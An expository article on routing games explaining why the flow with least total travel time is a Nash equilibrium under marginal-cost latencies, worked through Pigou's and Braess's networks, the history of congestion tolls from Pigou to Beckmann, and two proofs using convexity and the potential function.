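# Marginal-cost pricing in routing games: why the flow with least total travel time is a Nash equilibrium of modified latency functions

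## What are the two flows that the theorem compares?

A routing game is a mathematical model of traffic in a network that slows down as it fills up. Many travellers, such as drivers on roads or data packets on a computer network, cross the network at once. Each picks a route, and the time a route takes depends on how many others use all or part of it. Transport planners use such models to predict how commuters will spread over a city's roads, as Correa and Stier-Moses (2010) explain in *Wardrop Equilibria*, and computer scientists use them to study how much less efficient a network is when nobody directs its traffic.

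When travellers each take the fastest route available to them, the resulting traffic pattern usually does not minimise total travel time. A classical theorem relates this pattern to the one a planner would impose to minimise total travel time. The planner's pattern is exactly what self-interested travellers would settle into on the same network if its roads had different travel times, and a simple formula gives those times.

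*A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004) traces the problem to J. G. Kohl in 1841 and to the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 considered two roads between the same two places. The traffic researcher John Glen Wardrop stated both flow patterns as criteria in 1952. Martin Beckmann, Bartlett McGuire and Christopher Winsten gave them a rigorous mathematical form in a 1956 book.

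### The network and its traffic

The network is a directed graph, made up of nodes (such as junctions) and edges that each run one way from one node to another. Every edge e has a latency function ℓ_e(x), the time it takes to cross e when it carries an amount x of traffic. Latency is nonnegative and continuous, and it never decreases as traffic grows. Edges have no hard capacity, so an edge can carry any amount of traffic, though heavier traffic may take longer to cross. The model assumes that an edge's latency depends only on its own traffic, which is a simplification, since at a real junction the cars on one street delay those on the street that crosses it.

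A commodity consists of a source s_i, a destination t_i and a rate r_i, which is the amount of traffic that must travel from s_i to t_i. The rate is fixed and does not change with congestion. A network may have one commodity or many, and different commodities may share edges and so slow each other down.

A flow f assigns all this traffic to paths. It consists of a number f_P ≥ 0 for each path P, and the numbers for the paths of commodity i add up to r_i. The edge flow f_e is the total traffic that crosses edge e, which is the sum of f_P over every path P that contains e. The latency of a path is the sum of the latencies of its edges at the traffic they carry:

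ℓ_P(f) = Σ_{e in P} ℓ_e(f_e).

Different flows can have the same edge flows. Suppose every trip from s to t passes through a midpoint, with two parallel roads, a and b, before it and two more, c and d, after it. If half of one unit of traffic takes a then c and the other half takes b then d, each road carries half a unit. The same is true if half takes a then d and the other half takes b then c. Each road's travel time is the same in both cases, so for most purposes only the edge flows matter.

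The total latency C(f) is everyone's travel time added up. There are two ways to write it:

C(f) = Σ_P f_P · ℓ_P(f) = Σ_e f_e · ℓ_e(f_e).

The sum over paths adds up the travel times of all travellers, since f_P travellers each spend ℓ_P(f) on path P. Each path's latency is the sum of its edges' latencies, so we can regroup the terms by edge. The latency ℓ_e(f_e) then appears once for every path P through e, with weight f_P, and these weights add up to f_e. The resulting sum over edges is easier to work with because each term depends only on the traffic on that edge.

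### Why a traveller can ignore his own effect

The traffic in this model is nonatomic, meaning that it consists of infinitely many travellers who are each a negligible part of the whole. Atomic traffic has finitely many travellers, each of whom makes up a non-negligible share.

A traveller of size δ who switches from path P to path Q adds δ to the traffic on every edge of Q that is not in P, so he meets a slightly higher latency than the ℓ_Q(f) he observed before switching. *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2002) first defines an equilibrium as a flow in which no amount δ of traffic can lower its latency by switching paths, counting the congestion it brings along. The paper then lets δ shrink to zero. Because latencies are continuous, the extra latency also goes to zero, and the condition compares only the current latencies of the paths. For example, on a road whose latency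 equals its share of all traffic, one driver in a hundred adds 0.01 to the latency by joining, and one driver in a million adds 0.000001.

This concerns only the traveller's own journey. He also delays everyone else on the road, and their total added delay may not be small compared with his own travel time.

Real traffic is finite, and the usual justification for modelling it as a continuous flow is that the flow approximates a game with very many small players. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020) treats this idea formally, which earlier authors had proved only in special cases. In one of its examples, each of n players chooses between two routes by tossing a fair coin. The number of players on each route is random, but as n grows, the share on each approaches one half, which is the equilibrium of the nonatomic game.

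### The Nash flow and the optimal flow

A Nash flow is a flow in which every path that carries traffic is a fastest path for its commodity. In symbols, for every commodity i and any two of its paths P and Q with f_P > 0,

ℓ_P(f) ≤ ℓ_Q(f).

If two paths of the same commodity both carry traffic, the inequality holds in both directions, so their latencies are equal. If L_i is this common latency for commodity i, the total latency of a Nash flow is the sum of r_i · L_i over the commodities. Roughgarden and Tardos interpret a Nash flow as a steady state, such as commuters might reach by making the same trip every rush hour. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten proved that every network has at least one Nash flow and that all its Nash flows have the same total latency.

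An optimal flow f* minimises C(f) among all flows that carry the required traffic. The definition places no condition on individuals, so two people making the same trip may have quite different travel times, and one may have good reason to switch routes.

These two flows are modern versions of Wardrop's two criteria. One requires equal journey times on all the routes in use and longer ones on the rest. The other requires the smallest average journey time, which is equivalent to the smallest total because the amount of traffic is fixed. Stella Dafermos and Frederick Sparrow named the criteria "user-optimized" and "system-optimizing" in 1969, and transport researchers still speak of a user equilibrium (or Wardrop equilibrium) and a system optimum. *Endogenous Information in Routing Games* (2026) still uses the same equilibrium condition and the same two sums for total latency.

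### Pigou's two roads

Pigou's original passage, which McDonald (2013) reprints in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, describes two roads without giving numbers. Pigou observed that moving a few carts from one road to the other could greatly ease the journey for the carts still on the first, while hardly slowing the second. The version now standard, which Roughgarden (2002) works through in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, has one unit of traffic travelling from s to t over two parallel links. The wide link has a latency of 1 hour however much traffic it carries, and the narrow link has a latency of x hours, where x is the traffic on it.

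In the Nash flow everyone takes the narrow link. Its latency is then 1, the same as the wide link's, so nobody gains by switching. No other flow is stable, because if anyone is on the wide link then x is below 1 and the narrow link is faster. The total latency is 1 · 1 = 1.

The unused wide link is exactly as fast as the narrow one here, which is why the definition of a Nash flow uses "≤". Wardrop's wording, read literally, requires an unused route to be strictly slower, so Pigou's network would have no equilibrium under that reading.

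For the optimal flow, put x on the narrow link and 1 − x on the wide one. The total latency is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1 = (x − ½)² + ¾.

The square is zero at x = ½ and positive everywhere else, so the optimal flow splits the traffic evenly, and its total latency is 3/4. The average journey falls from 60 minutes to 45. Drivers on the wide link still need an hour, as they did in the Nash flow, while drivers on the narrow link need half an hour. The optimal flow is not a Nash equilibrium, because any driver on the wide link could halve their travel time by switching to the narrow link.

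### Braess's four-node network

In Pigou's network, half of the travellers are no better off under the optimal flow than at equilibrium. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found a network where every traveller is better off under the optimal flow, and where adding a road makes the equilibrium worse.

In the usual simplified version, one unit of traffic goes from s to t through v or w. The edges s→v and w→t have latency x, and the edges v→t and s→w have latency 1, so a route that carries traffic x takes 1 + x. In the Nash flow, the traffic splits evenly and every journey takes 3/2. This split is also optimal. If a share a of the traffic takes one route, the total travel time is a(1 + a) + (1 − a)(2 − a) = 1 + a² + (1 − a)², which is smallest at a = ½, where it equals 3/2.

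Adding an edge v→w with latency 0 opens a third route, s→v→w→t, which uses both congestible edges and neither constant one. A traveller at v can reach t directly in time 1, or through w in a time equal to the traffic on w→t, which is never more than 1. A traveller going from s to w has the same choice between the direct edge and the path through v. The new route is therefore never slower than either old one, and it is strictly faster than at least one of them while anyone still uses the old routes. So the only Nash flow has all the traffic on the new route, with latency 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. No single traveller gains by switching back, because each old route now also takes 1 + 1 = 2.

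The optimal flow does not change. Let a be the traffic on s→v→t and b the traffic on s→w→t, with the rest on the new route. Then s→v carries 1 − b and w→t carries 1 − a, and the total latency is

[(1 − b)² + b] + [(1 − a)² + a].

Each bracket is the total latency of Pigou's network, with b or a on the wide link. Both are at least 3/4 and equal 3/4 when a = b = ½, so the minimum total is 3/2, with the new edge empty. The Braess network is in effect two copies of Pigou's network in a row, and the free edge lets the same traffic use the narrow link of both. With that edge in place, the even split is no longer a Nash flow, because the new route would take only ½ + 0 + ½ = 1, compared with 3/2 on the old ones.

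Braess used different numbers. In the English translation, Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005), *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*, six units of traffic cross a four-node network. In the best arrangement, nobody uses the middle road and every journey takes 83. In equilibrium, two units take each of the three routes and every journey takes 92. The effect depends on the volume of traffic. With two units everybody uses the middle road, and with twenty nobody does, and in both cases the equilibrium is also the best arrangement.

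Braess also meant something different by "optimal". His optimal flow minimises the longest travel time that anyone faces, and he left it to traffic planners to choose between that standard and the average. Both standards give the same optimal flow in his example, but not in Pigou's network. There the longest journey takes an hour however the traffic divides, so the Nash flow is as good as any other by Braess's standard. The finding that selfish routing wastes time in Pigou's network therefore depends on judging flows by total travel time.

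The paradox also occurs in a mechanical device, so it does not depend on anything peculiar to drivers. Roughgarden and Tardos describe the device, which is due to Joel Cohen and Paul Horowitz. A weight hangs from two springs joined end to end by a taut string, with two slack strings alongside. Cutting the taut string makes the weight rise, because the springs then share the load instead of each bearing all of it. The taut string corresponds to the free edge, and the stretched length of the device corresponds to travel time.

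### The price of anarchy

The natural measure of the loss in a given network is the total latency of a Nash flow divided by that of an optimal flow. The price of anarchy is the largest value of this ratio over a class of networks. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) introduced the idea as the "coordination ratio" in *Worst-case Equilibria*, which first appeared as a conference paper in 1999. They studied finitely many users on parallel links, where one game can have good and bad equilibria, so they compared the worst equilibrium with the optimum. In a nonatomic routing game, all Nash flows have the same total latency, so the ratio is the same whichever one is used.

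In Pigou's network the ratio is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. In the Braess network it is 2 ÷ 3/2 = 4/3 with the middle edge and 1 without it. Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, remarks that the agreement at 4/3 is not entirely a coincidence, because the ratio cannot exceed 4/3 in any network whose latencies are affine (of the form ax + b with a and b nonnegative).

In both networks, the optimal flow is not a Nash flow because some travellers could switch to a faster route. The even split in Pigou's network would be an equilibrium if the two links were equally slow at that split, but with latencies 1 and x they are not. Other latency functions on the same two links could make the even split an equilibrium. It is less obvious whether a single rule for changing latency functions, applied to each edge separately, would make the original optimal flow an equilibrium in every network, and what game the travellers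 would then be playing.

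## What is the marginal cost of an edge?

Replacing each edge's latency with its marginal cost makes the optimal flow an equilibrium in every such network. The marginal cost is the rate at which the total latency on an edge rises as traffic joins it. We can find it by adding a small amount of traffic to one edge and working out who loses time and how much.

### Adding a little traffic

Suppose an edge carries traffic x, so its travellers together spend x · ℓ(x) on it. A further amount δ now joins. The latency rises from ℓ(x) to roughly ℓ(x) + δ · ℓ'(x), where ℓ'(x) is the slope of the latency function at x. The new total is

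(x + δ) · (ℓ(x) + δ · ℓ'(x)) = x · ℓ(x) + δ · ℓ(x) + x · ℓ'(x) · δ + δ² · ℓ'(x).

The term δ · ℓ(x) is the newcomers' own travel time. The term x · ℓ'(x) · δ is the delay they impose on the traffic already there, since x travellers each take δ · ℓ'(x) longer. What remains, δ² · ℓ'(x), is the delay that the newcomers cause one another. It is of order δ², as is the error from treating a smooth latency curve as a straight line over so short a stretch, so both become negligible as δ shrinks. Dividing the increase by δ and letting δ go to zero gives the marginal-cost latency:

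ℓ*(x) = ℓ(x) + x · ℓ'(x).

The product rule gives the same result, because ℓ*(x) is the derivative of x · ℓ(x). Differentiating the factor x, the amount of traffic, leaves ℓ(x), the newcomer's own time. Differentiating the factor ℓ(x) leaves x · ℓ'(x), the externality term. Roughgarden and Tardos call this the "conscientious" term, because it appears in the condition for an optimal flow but not in the condition for a Nash flow.

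The narrow link of Pigou's network has a latency of x hours when it carries x units of traffic. At half a unit, the total latency is 0.5² = 0.25. If another 0.01 units join, the total rises by 0.0101 to 0.51² = 0.2601. The added traffic's travel time at the old latency accounts for 0.005 of this rise, the delay it causes the existing traffic for another 0.005, and the delay it causes itself for only 0.0001.

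The externality term does not vanish when each traveller is negligible. Suppose a million drivers use Pigou's two roads and half of them are on the narrow one. One more driver there slows each of the others by a millionth of an hour, or 0.0036 seconds. Across 500,000 drivers, that delay adds up to half an hour, the same as the newcomer's own travel time.

### Marginal costs of common latency functions

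The same calculation works for any latency function with a slope. These are the families that appear most often:

| Latency function | ℓ(x) | Externality term x · ℓ'(x) | Marginal cost ℓ*(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | b | 0 | b |
| Affine | ax + b | ax | 2ax + b |
| Monomial | x^p | p · x^p | (p + 1) · x^p |
| Queueing delay | 1/(u − x) | x/(u − x)² | u/(u − x)² |
| Road planning | t(1 + 0.15(x/c)⁴) | 0.6t(x/c)⁴ | t(1 + 0.75(x/c)⁴) |

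A constant latency is its own marginal cost, since extra traffic slows nobody down. An affine latency ax + b has marginal cost 2ax + b, so only the part that depends on traffic doubles. The marginal cost is therefore 2x on Pigou's narrow link and 1 on the wide link. These are equal at x = ½, which is the optimal split.

The queueing delay is the average time a packet spends at a link that can handle u packets per second, when x packets per second arrive at random and processing times are also random. Queueing theorists call this an M/M/1 queue. The formula holds only for x below u, so it violates the assumption that an edge can take any amount of traffic. Suppose u is 100. At 50 packets per second, each packet takes 20 milliseconds, and one more packet delays the others by 20 milliseconds in total. At 90 packets per second, each packet takes 100 milliseconds, five times as long, and one more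 delays the others by 900 milliseconds in total, 45 times as much.

Road planners commonly use the last formula in the table, which comes from the US Bureau of Public Roads. Here t is the travel time on the empty road and c is the road's nominal capacity, which traffic can exceed. Suppose t is 10 minutes. At half capacity, a trip takes just over 10 minutes, and one more car delays the other drivers by about 22 seconds in total. At capacity, a trip takes 11.5 minutes and one more car adds 6 minutes to the others' total travel time. At 50 per cent above capacity, a trip takes 17.6 minutes and one more car adds 30.4 minutes. Because of the fourth power, the total delay a driver causes others is always four times the delay that driver experiences relative to an empty road.

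A traveller experiences the latency at the current traffic, but the delay he causes others depends on the slope of the latency function, which he has no reason to notice. If the latency is x^p, a driver on a full narrow road (x = 1) takes one hour whatever p is, but he delays the others by a total of p hours, which is one hour for x and four hours for x⁴. In general, the ratio of the delay he imposes to the delay he experiences is x · ℓ'(x)/ℓ(x). Economists call this ratio an elasticity. It is the percentage by which latency rises when traffic rises by one per cent, and for x^p it is always p.

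A planner can therefore gain more by moving a few people off a road whose latency rises steeply. If the narrow link has latency x⁴, the two marginal costs are equal when 5x⁴ = 1, which puts about two thirds of the traffic on the narrow link. Moving the other third to the wide link cuts the travel time on the narrow link from 60 minutes to 12, while the drivers who move still take an hour.

### Average cost and marginal cost

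Economists describe the same difference with two cost curves. The total cost of x travellers on an edge is x · ℓ(x), so the average cost is ℓ(x). Everyone on the edge, including a newcomer, takes this time, so a traveller choosing a route considers the average cost. A planner who wants the smallest total considers the marginal cost ℓ*(x), the rate at which the total cost changes with x.

Suppose 100 drivers each take 30 minutes, and one more driver raises everyone's time to 30.2 minutes. The total rises from 3,000 minutes to 3,050.2, so the marginal cost of the extra driver is 50.2 minutes, compared with an average cost of 30.2. The extra driver spends 30.2 of those 50.2 minutes himself, and the other 100 together lose the remaining 20.

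Some writers call ℓ(x) the marginal private cost and ℓ*(x) the marginal social cost. The latency ℓ(x) is both an average cost and a marginal private cost, because a negligible traveller who makes one more trip takes the average time for that road.

### Pigou's carts and Knight's trucks

Economists compared these curves for whole industries before they applied them to roads. In his 1912 book *Wealth and Welfare*, Pigou drew an industry's ordinary supply curve and, beside it, a curve for the amount by which the industry's total expenses rise with each further unit. The economist Allyn Young reviewed the book. In a footnote, Young (1913), in *Pigou's Wealth and Welfare*, noted that the area under the marginal curve up to x equals x times the supply price. In the notation of traffic, this is

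∫₀ˣ ℓ*(t) dt = x · ℓ(x),

which is the definition of ℓ* in integral form. Young also quoted Pigou's remark that the two curves coincide when the supply curve is flat, and that they move apart faster the more sharply it slopes.

Pigou concluded that a competitive industry with rising costs produces too much and that a tax could correct this. Young accepted the curve as a tool for studying monopoly but rejected Pigou's use of it. When farmers grow more wheat, land rents rise, so their total expenses increase by more than the cost of the extra labour and capital. The higher rent moves money from farmers to landowners without using up any more land, so part of the gap between the two curves is a transfer rather than a real cost to society. Young's objection does not apply to ℓ*, because the time that drivers lose in a traffic jam does not go to anyone else.

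Pigou replied in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He conceded Young's point about rising prices for land and other inputs, but maintained that competitive industries with diminishing returns still produce too much, and he illustrated this with the two roads. Without a tax, he argued, carts spread out until driving a typical cart is equally troublesome on both roads, and a well-chosen tax on the crowded road would improve on this by moving a few carts to the other.

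Later writers often credit Pigou with using this example to explain external effects, which are costs that people impose on others without paying for them. McDonald shows that this was not its purpose, since the passage belongs to a discussion of simple competition in which Pigou assumed there were no such effects. Pigou's own examples of external effects included London's smoke but not traffic. The contents list of *The Economics of Welfare* fits this reading, since it puts uncompensated harms to the public and diminishing returns in separate chapters. McDonald infers that Pigou thought of each road as an industry with cart trips as its output.

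In his 1924 reply, *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost*, the economist Frank Knight described trucks choosing between a broad road with a poor surface and a better road that is narrow and becomes congested. He argued that a private owner maximises his income by charging a rent that stops further use at the point that is best for society.

A short calculation shows why this works. Let the broad road cost every trucker c, however many use it. Truckers will use the narrow road as long as its latency plus the toll is no more than c, so with traffic x the owner can charge c − ℓ(x). His revenue is

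x · (c − ℓ(x)) = c · x − x · ℓ(x).

The owner's revenue, x(c − ℓ(x)), is largest where its derivative, c − ℓ*(x), is zero. He therefore chooses the traffic at which the marginal cost of the narrow road equals the cost of the broad one, as a planner would, and his toll equals the externality term x · ℓ'(x). With Pigou's numbers, the revenue is x(1 − x), which is largest at x = ½, where the toll is worth half an hour. The owner collects ½ · ½ = ¼, which is the whole fall in total latency from 1 to ¾, so his interest coincides with the planner's.

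Knight's result depends on the free, uncongested alternative. *Private Access Fees and Congestion* (Salant and Seegert, 2015) proves that the result extends to any number of congestible roads with competing owners, provided that some drivers still use an uncongested road. Without that road, the result generally fails unless the congestible roads are identical. An owner who lowers his toll in that case draws drivers from his rival's road, which becomes faster as they leave. He needs a deeper cut to attract each extra driver, so he keeps his toll higher. With two roads, the first owner's toll is x₁ · (ℓ₁'(x₁) + ℓ₂'(x₂)), while the externality term is only x₁ · ℓ₁'(x₁).

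Tolls set by rival owners can make total latency higher than it would be without tolls. Suppose one unit of traffic chooses between roads with latencies x and 2x. Without tolls, two thirds of the traffic takes the first road, both roads take 2/3 of an hour, and this split minimizes total latency. With rival owners, the first charges 5/3 and the second 4/3, so only 5/9 of the traffic takes the first road and total latency rises from 54/81 to 57/81.

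Pigou left the two roads out of the second edition of his book and every later one. Writers disagree about how much he gave up. He admitted in 1924 that Young's criticism was largely valid for long-run problems, and McDonald treats the removal as part of Pigou's retreat on diminishing returns. Howard Ellis and William Fellner, who reviewed the controversy in 1943, thought the example had never fitted Pigou's own position. Salant and Seegert call his apparent surrender "far too hasty". Their objection seems right for traffic, because the example correctly described a road that nobody owns, and most roads have no private owner who could charge Knight's toll. The example did not support Pigou's claim about industries.

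*The Transition from Pigou's Ideas on Road Pricing to Their Application* (2020) lists the economists who took up Pigou's few lines on road pricing, including Richard Kahn and Jacob Viner in the 1930s. Transport economists did so only in the 1950s. McDonald suggests that a widely used 1952 collection of readings, which reprinted Knight's article, may have brought the example back, and he credits Alan Walters with reviving it in a 1954 article on motor taxation. Walters described the narrow road in terms of private and social cost. One more vehicle raises the costs of those already there, but the increase does not appear in its owner's accounts. He recommended a tax to close the gap between the two costs and suggested a special licence for driving in central London during the day.

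Two years later, Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten began with the two roads and moved on to networks with many origins and destinations. They described the difference between social and private cost on each road as the total flow times the increase in the average user's cost from one more unit of traffic, or x · ℓ'(x). Their book also gives the first proof that adding this term to every edge's latency makes the optimal flow a Nash flow.

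## Why is a flow optimal exactly when it is a Nash flow for the marginal-cost latencies?

The theorem's one condition on the latency functions is that the total latency x · ℓ(x) on every edge is a convex function of the traffic x. This means that its slope, the marginal cost ℓ*(x), never falls as x grows. Roughgarden calls such latency functions standard, and they include constant, affine, monomial, queueing and road-planning latencies.

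The theorem says that if every latency function in a network is standard, a flow is optimal exactly when it is a Nash flow for the latencies ℓ*_e. The network, the commodities and their rates stay as they were. In symbols, f is optimal if and only if, for every commodity and any two of its paths P and Q with f_P > 0,

ℓ*_P(f) ≤ ℓ*_Q(f),

where ℓ*_P(f) is the sum of the marginal costs ℓ*_e(f_e) over the edges of P. This is the definition of a Nash flow with a star on each latency.

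### Moving traffic from one path to another

Suppose first that f is optimal. Write c_e(x) = x · ℓ_e(x) for the total latency on edge e, so that C(f) is the sum of c_e(f_e) over the edges. Let P be a path that carries traffic and Q another path of the same commodity, and move a small amount δ from P to Q. The new flow still carries the required traffic. Edges that lie on both paths lose δ and gain δ, so nothing changes there. Edges only on Q gain δ and edges only on P lose it. The total latency therefore changes by

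Σ_{e in Q, not P} [c_e(f_e + δ) − c_e(f_e)] − Σ_{e in P, not Q} [c_e(f_e) − c_e(f_e − δ)].

Divide by δ and let δ shrink to zero. Each bracket becomes the slope of c_e at f_e, which is ℓ*_e(f_e), and the whole expression becomes

Σ_{e in Q, not P} ℓ*_e(f_e) − Σ_{e in P, not Q} ℓ*_e(f_e) = ℓ*_Q(f) − ℓ*_P(f).

The last step adds the marginal costs of the shared edges to both sums, which does not change their difference. If the difference were negative, a small enough δ would lower the total latency, so f would not be optimal. Therefore ℓ*_P(f) ≤ ℓ*_Q(f), and an optimal flow uses only paths of least marginal cost.

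Suppose one unit of traffic is split between two parallel links with latencies x + 1 and 2x. In the Nash flow the first link carries 1/3 and the second 2/3, because both then have latency 4/3. Their marginal costs, 2x + 1 and 4x, are 5/3 and 8/3. Moving δ from the second link to the first changes the total latency by −δ + 3δ², where the −δ term comes from the difference in marginal costs. The Nash flow is therefore not optimal, and a planner can improve it by moving a small amount of traffic from the link with the higher marginal cost to the other.

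### Why no distant flow does better

The argument so far considers only small shifts between two paths and does not use convexity. We need convexity to conclude that a flow that no such shift can improve is also at least as good as every other flow.

A convex curve lies on or above each of its tangent lines. On edge e, the tangent to c_e at f_e has slope ℓ*_e(f_e), so for any other amount of traffic g_e,

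c_e(g_e) ≥ c_e(f_e) + ℓ*_e(f_e) · (g_e − f_e).

Roughgarden and Tardos explain the inequality in terms of estimates. Suppose someone predicts the cost of changing an edge's traffic by multiplying the change by the current marginal cost. The prediction is too low if traffic rises, and it promises too large a saving if traffic falls. In either case, the true total is at least the predicted one. Adding up the edges gives, for any flow g that carries the same traffic,

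C(g) ≥ C(f) + Σ_e ℓ*_e(f_e) · (g_e − f_e).

If f is a Nash flow for ℓ*, the sum on the right is never negative. This follows from a general property of Nash flows, which holds for any latency functions. Let f be a Nash flow for latencies ℓ, and freeze the cost of each edge at ℓ_e(f_e), so that it no longer responds to traffic. At these frozen costs any flow g costs

Σ_e ℓ_e(f_e) · g_e = Σ_P g_P · ℓ_P(f).

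Every path of commodity i costs at least L_i, the latency of its fastest path under f, so g costs at least the sum of r_i · L_i. The flow f itself uses only fastest paths and costs exactly that sum. Hence

Σ_e ℓ_e(f_e) · f_e ≤ Σ_e ℓ_e(f_e) · g_e for every flow g.

Conversely, if f satisfies the inequality for every g, then f is a Nash flow, since otherwise moving some traffic to a faster path would give a g with a lower frozen cost.

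By this property, if f is a Nash flow for the latencies ℓ*, then Σ_e ℓ*_e(f_e) · (g_e − f_e) ≥ 0 for every flow g. Hence C(g) ≥ C(f) for every g, so f is optimal, which completes the first proof.

The argument does not show that ordinary Nash flows are optimal, because the tangent to x · ℓ(x) has slope ℓ*, not ℓ. In Pigou's network, both links have latency 1 at the Nash flow. If those latencies stayed fixed, every division of the traffic would have a total travel time of 1. But the narrow link's latency falls as traffic leaves it, so the even split has a total travel time of 3/4.

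M. J. Smith proposed the frozen-cost characterisation of equilibrium in 1979, and Stella Dafermos recognised it as a variational inequality in 1980. According to Boyce and colleagues, this made it possible to model networks in which the traffic on one road delays drivers on another, where an equilibrium need not solve any minimisation problem.

### The common marginal cost as a multiplier

The same condition comes out of a standard tool of optimisation, the conditions that Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published in 1951 for minimising a function under constraints. Here the function is C(f), and the constraints are that each commodity's path flows add up to r_i and that no path flow is negative. Each constraint gets a number, its multiplier: λ_i for the rate of commodity i, and ν_P ≥ 0 for the requirement that f_P ≥ 0. The conditions are

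ℓ*_P(f) = λ_i + ν_P and ν_P · f_P = 0.

If path P carries traffic, ν_P is zero by the second equation, so the path's marginal cost equals λ_i. If P carries no traffic, its marginal cost is at least λ_i. The multiplier λ_i is therefore the common marginal cost of all the paths that commodity i uses. Every optimal flow meets these conditions because the constraints are linear, and every flow that meets them is optimal because C is convex.

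The multiplier λ_i is also the rate at which the least possible total latency rises as r_i grows. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019), in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, prove results of this kind for networks with one origin and one destination. In Pigou's network, for example, if the rate r is below ½, the planner sends everyone down the narrow link. The total is then r², which rises at rate 2r, the narrow link's marginal cost. Above ½, the narrow link keeps its half unit and the rest takes the wide link, so the total is ¼ + (r − ½) = r − ¼. This rises at rate 1, which is the marginal cost of both links.

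The condition for an efficient flow was worked out before the condition for equilibrium. *Insights into the Why, How and When of the Traffic Network Equilibrium* (Boyce, 2005) reviews the working papers behind the 1956 book. By August 1952, Beckmann and McGuire had used the new Kuhn–Tucker results to show that when traffic is efficient, all routes in use have equal marginal social cost. They did not yet have an equally clear account of how selfish drivers behave. An abstract from December 1953 suggests that Beckmann understood the equilibrium problem but had not yet formulated it. The manuscript was complete by May 1954.

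### A function that selfish travellers minimise

What they had found was a function of the flow whose smallest value occurs at the Nash flows. It is now known as the potential:

Φ(f) = Σ_e ∫₀^{f_e} ℓ_e(t) dt.

Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten introduced this sum in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1955), the RAND Corporation version of their book, to prove that an equilibrium exists. Boyce remarks that they gave it no interpretation. They did observe that equilibria in mechanics also solve minimum or maximum problems, which had prompted some "speculation about nature's grand design."

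If each edge fills gradually, the potential adds up the latency each bit of traffic meets as it joins, ignoring the delay that later traffic causes it. On Pigou's narrow link, latency rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the link fills, so a full link contributes ½ to the potential, although its total latency is 1.

The proof that Nash flows minimise Φ needs almost nothing new. Let h_e(x) be the integral of ℓ_e from 0 to x. Its slope is ℓ_e(x), which never decreases, so h_e is convex. The first proof used only two facts about c_e: it is convex, and its slope is ℓ*_e. With h_e in place of c_e, the slope is ℓ_e, and the proof shows that f minimises Φ exactly when

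ℓ_P(f) ≤ ℓ_Q(f) whenever f_P > 0.

That is the definition of a Nash flow. Moving a small amount δ of flow from path P to path Q changes the potential Φ by about δ · (ℓ_Q(f) − ℓ_P(f)), so a switch that saves the movers time always lowers Φ. The same switch may raise the total latency C, which also includes the delay to everyone else.

The second proof of the theorem is now one line. In the game with latencies ℓ*, the potential is

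Σ_e ∫₀^{f_e} ℓ*_e(t) dt = Σ_e f_e · ℓ_e(f_e) = C(f),

because ℓ*_e is the derivative of x · ℓ_e(x), which is zero at x = 0. The Nash flows of the modified game minimise its potential, its potential is the total latency of the original game, and so they are the optimal flows. Convexity of x · ℓ_e(x) enters as the requirement that ℓ*_e be nondecreasing, as any latency function must be.

I think most readers will find that this version explains the theorem better than the first, because it identifies what the travellers in the modified game jointly minimise. Current work also uses the result in this form. *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2026), for example, reduces the planner's problem to an equilibrium problem with transformed edge costs.

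According to *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, the least total latency equals the least potential under the marginal-cost latencies, whatever the amount of traffic between each origin and destination.

Every Nash flow is also an optimal flow for a modified set of latencies. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, replaces each latency with its average over all traffic levels from 0 to x, (1/x) ∫₀ˣ ℓ(t) dt. Multiplying this average by x gives back the integral, so the total latency under the averaged functions is the potential of the original game, which Nash flows minimize. On Pigou's links the averages are 1 and x/2, and the total x²/2 + 1 − x is smallest at x = 1, the Nash flow.

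Neither proof requires the choices to be paths. *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (2026) states the link between equilibria and the potential for games in which each player picks a set of resources from a list of permitted sets, and a set's cost is the sum of its resources' costs. Routing games are a special case, since a path is a set of edges.

### Existence and uniqueness

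The potential Φ makes it easier to prove that a Nash flow exists. It is a continuous function of the path flows, which range over a closed and bounded set because each lies between 0 and its commodity's rate. Φ therefore has a minimum on this set, and any flow that attains it is a Nash flow.

For uniqueness, suppose that f and g are both Nash flows, so that both give Φ its smallest value m. The flow halfway between them also carries the required traffic. Since each h_e is convex, its value at the midpoint is at most the average of its values at f_e and g_e, so the potential of the halfway flow is at most m. It cannot be less than m, so h_e must equal the average on every edge. A convex function does this only if it is a straight line between f_e and g_e. Its slope ℓ_e is then constant between them, and

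ℓ_e(f_e) = ℓ_e(g_e).

Each edge therefore has the same latency in every Nash flow, although the traffic on it may differ. For example, if two parallel links both have a constant latency of 1, every split of traffic between them is a Nash flow. If latencies are strictly increasing, the edge flows are also unique. Path latencies are sums of edge latencies, so each L_i is the same in every Nash flow, and so is the total latency Σ r_i · L_i.

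The same argument, applied to ℓ*, shows that each edge has the same marginal cost in every optimal flow, though its ordinary latency can differ between them. Suppose two units of traffic use two parallel links, each with latency x up to x = ½ and 1 − 1/(4x) beyond it. Above ½, the total latency on a link is x − ¼ and the marginal cost is 1, so every split that leaves at least half a unit on each link is optimal, with a total latency of 3/2. An equal split gives every traveller a latency of ¾, while a split into ½ and 3/2 gives some travellers ½ and the others 5/6.

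### Three networks

In Pigou's network the marginal costs, 1 and 2x, are equal at the even split, as the theorem requires of an optimal flow.

For the links with latencies x + 1 and 2x, let x be the traffic on the first. The two flows solve similar equations:

| | Condition | Traffic on the two links | Latencies | Total latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash flow | x + 1 = 2(1 − x) | 1/3 and 2/3 | 4/3 and 4/3 | 4/3 |
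| Optimal flow | 2x + 1 = 4(1 − x) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 3/2 and 1 | 5/4 |

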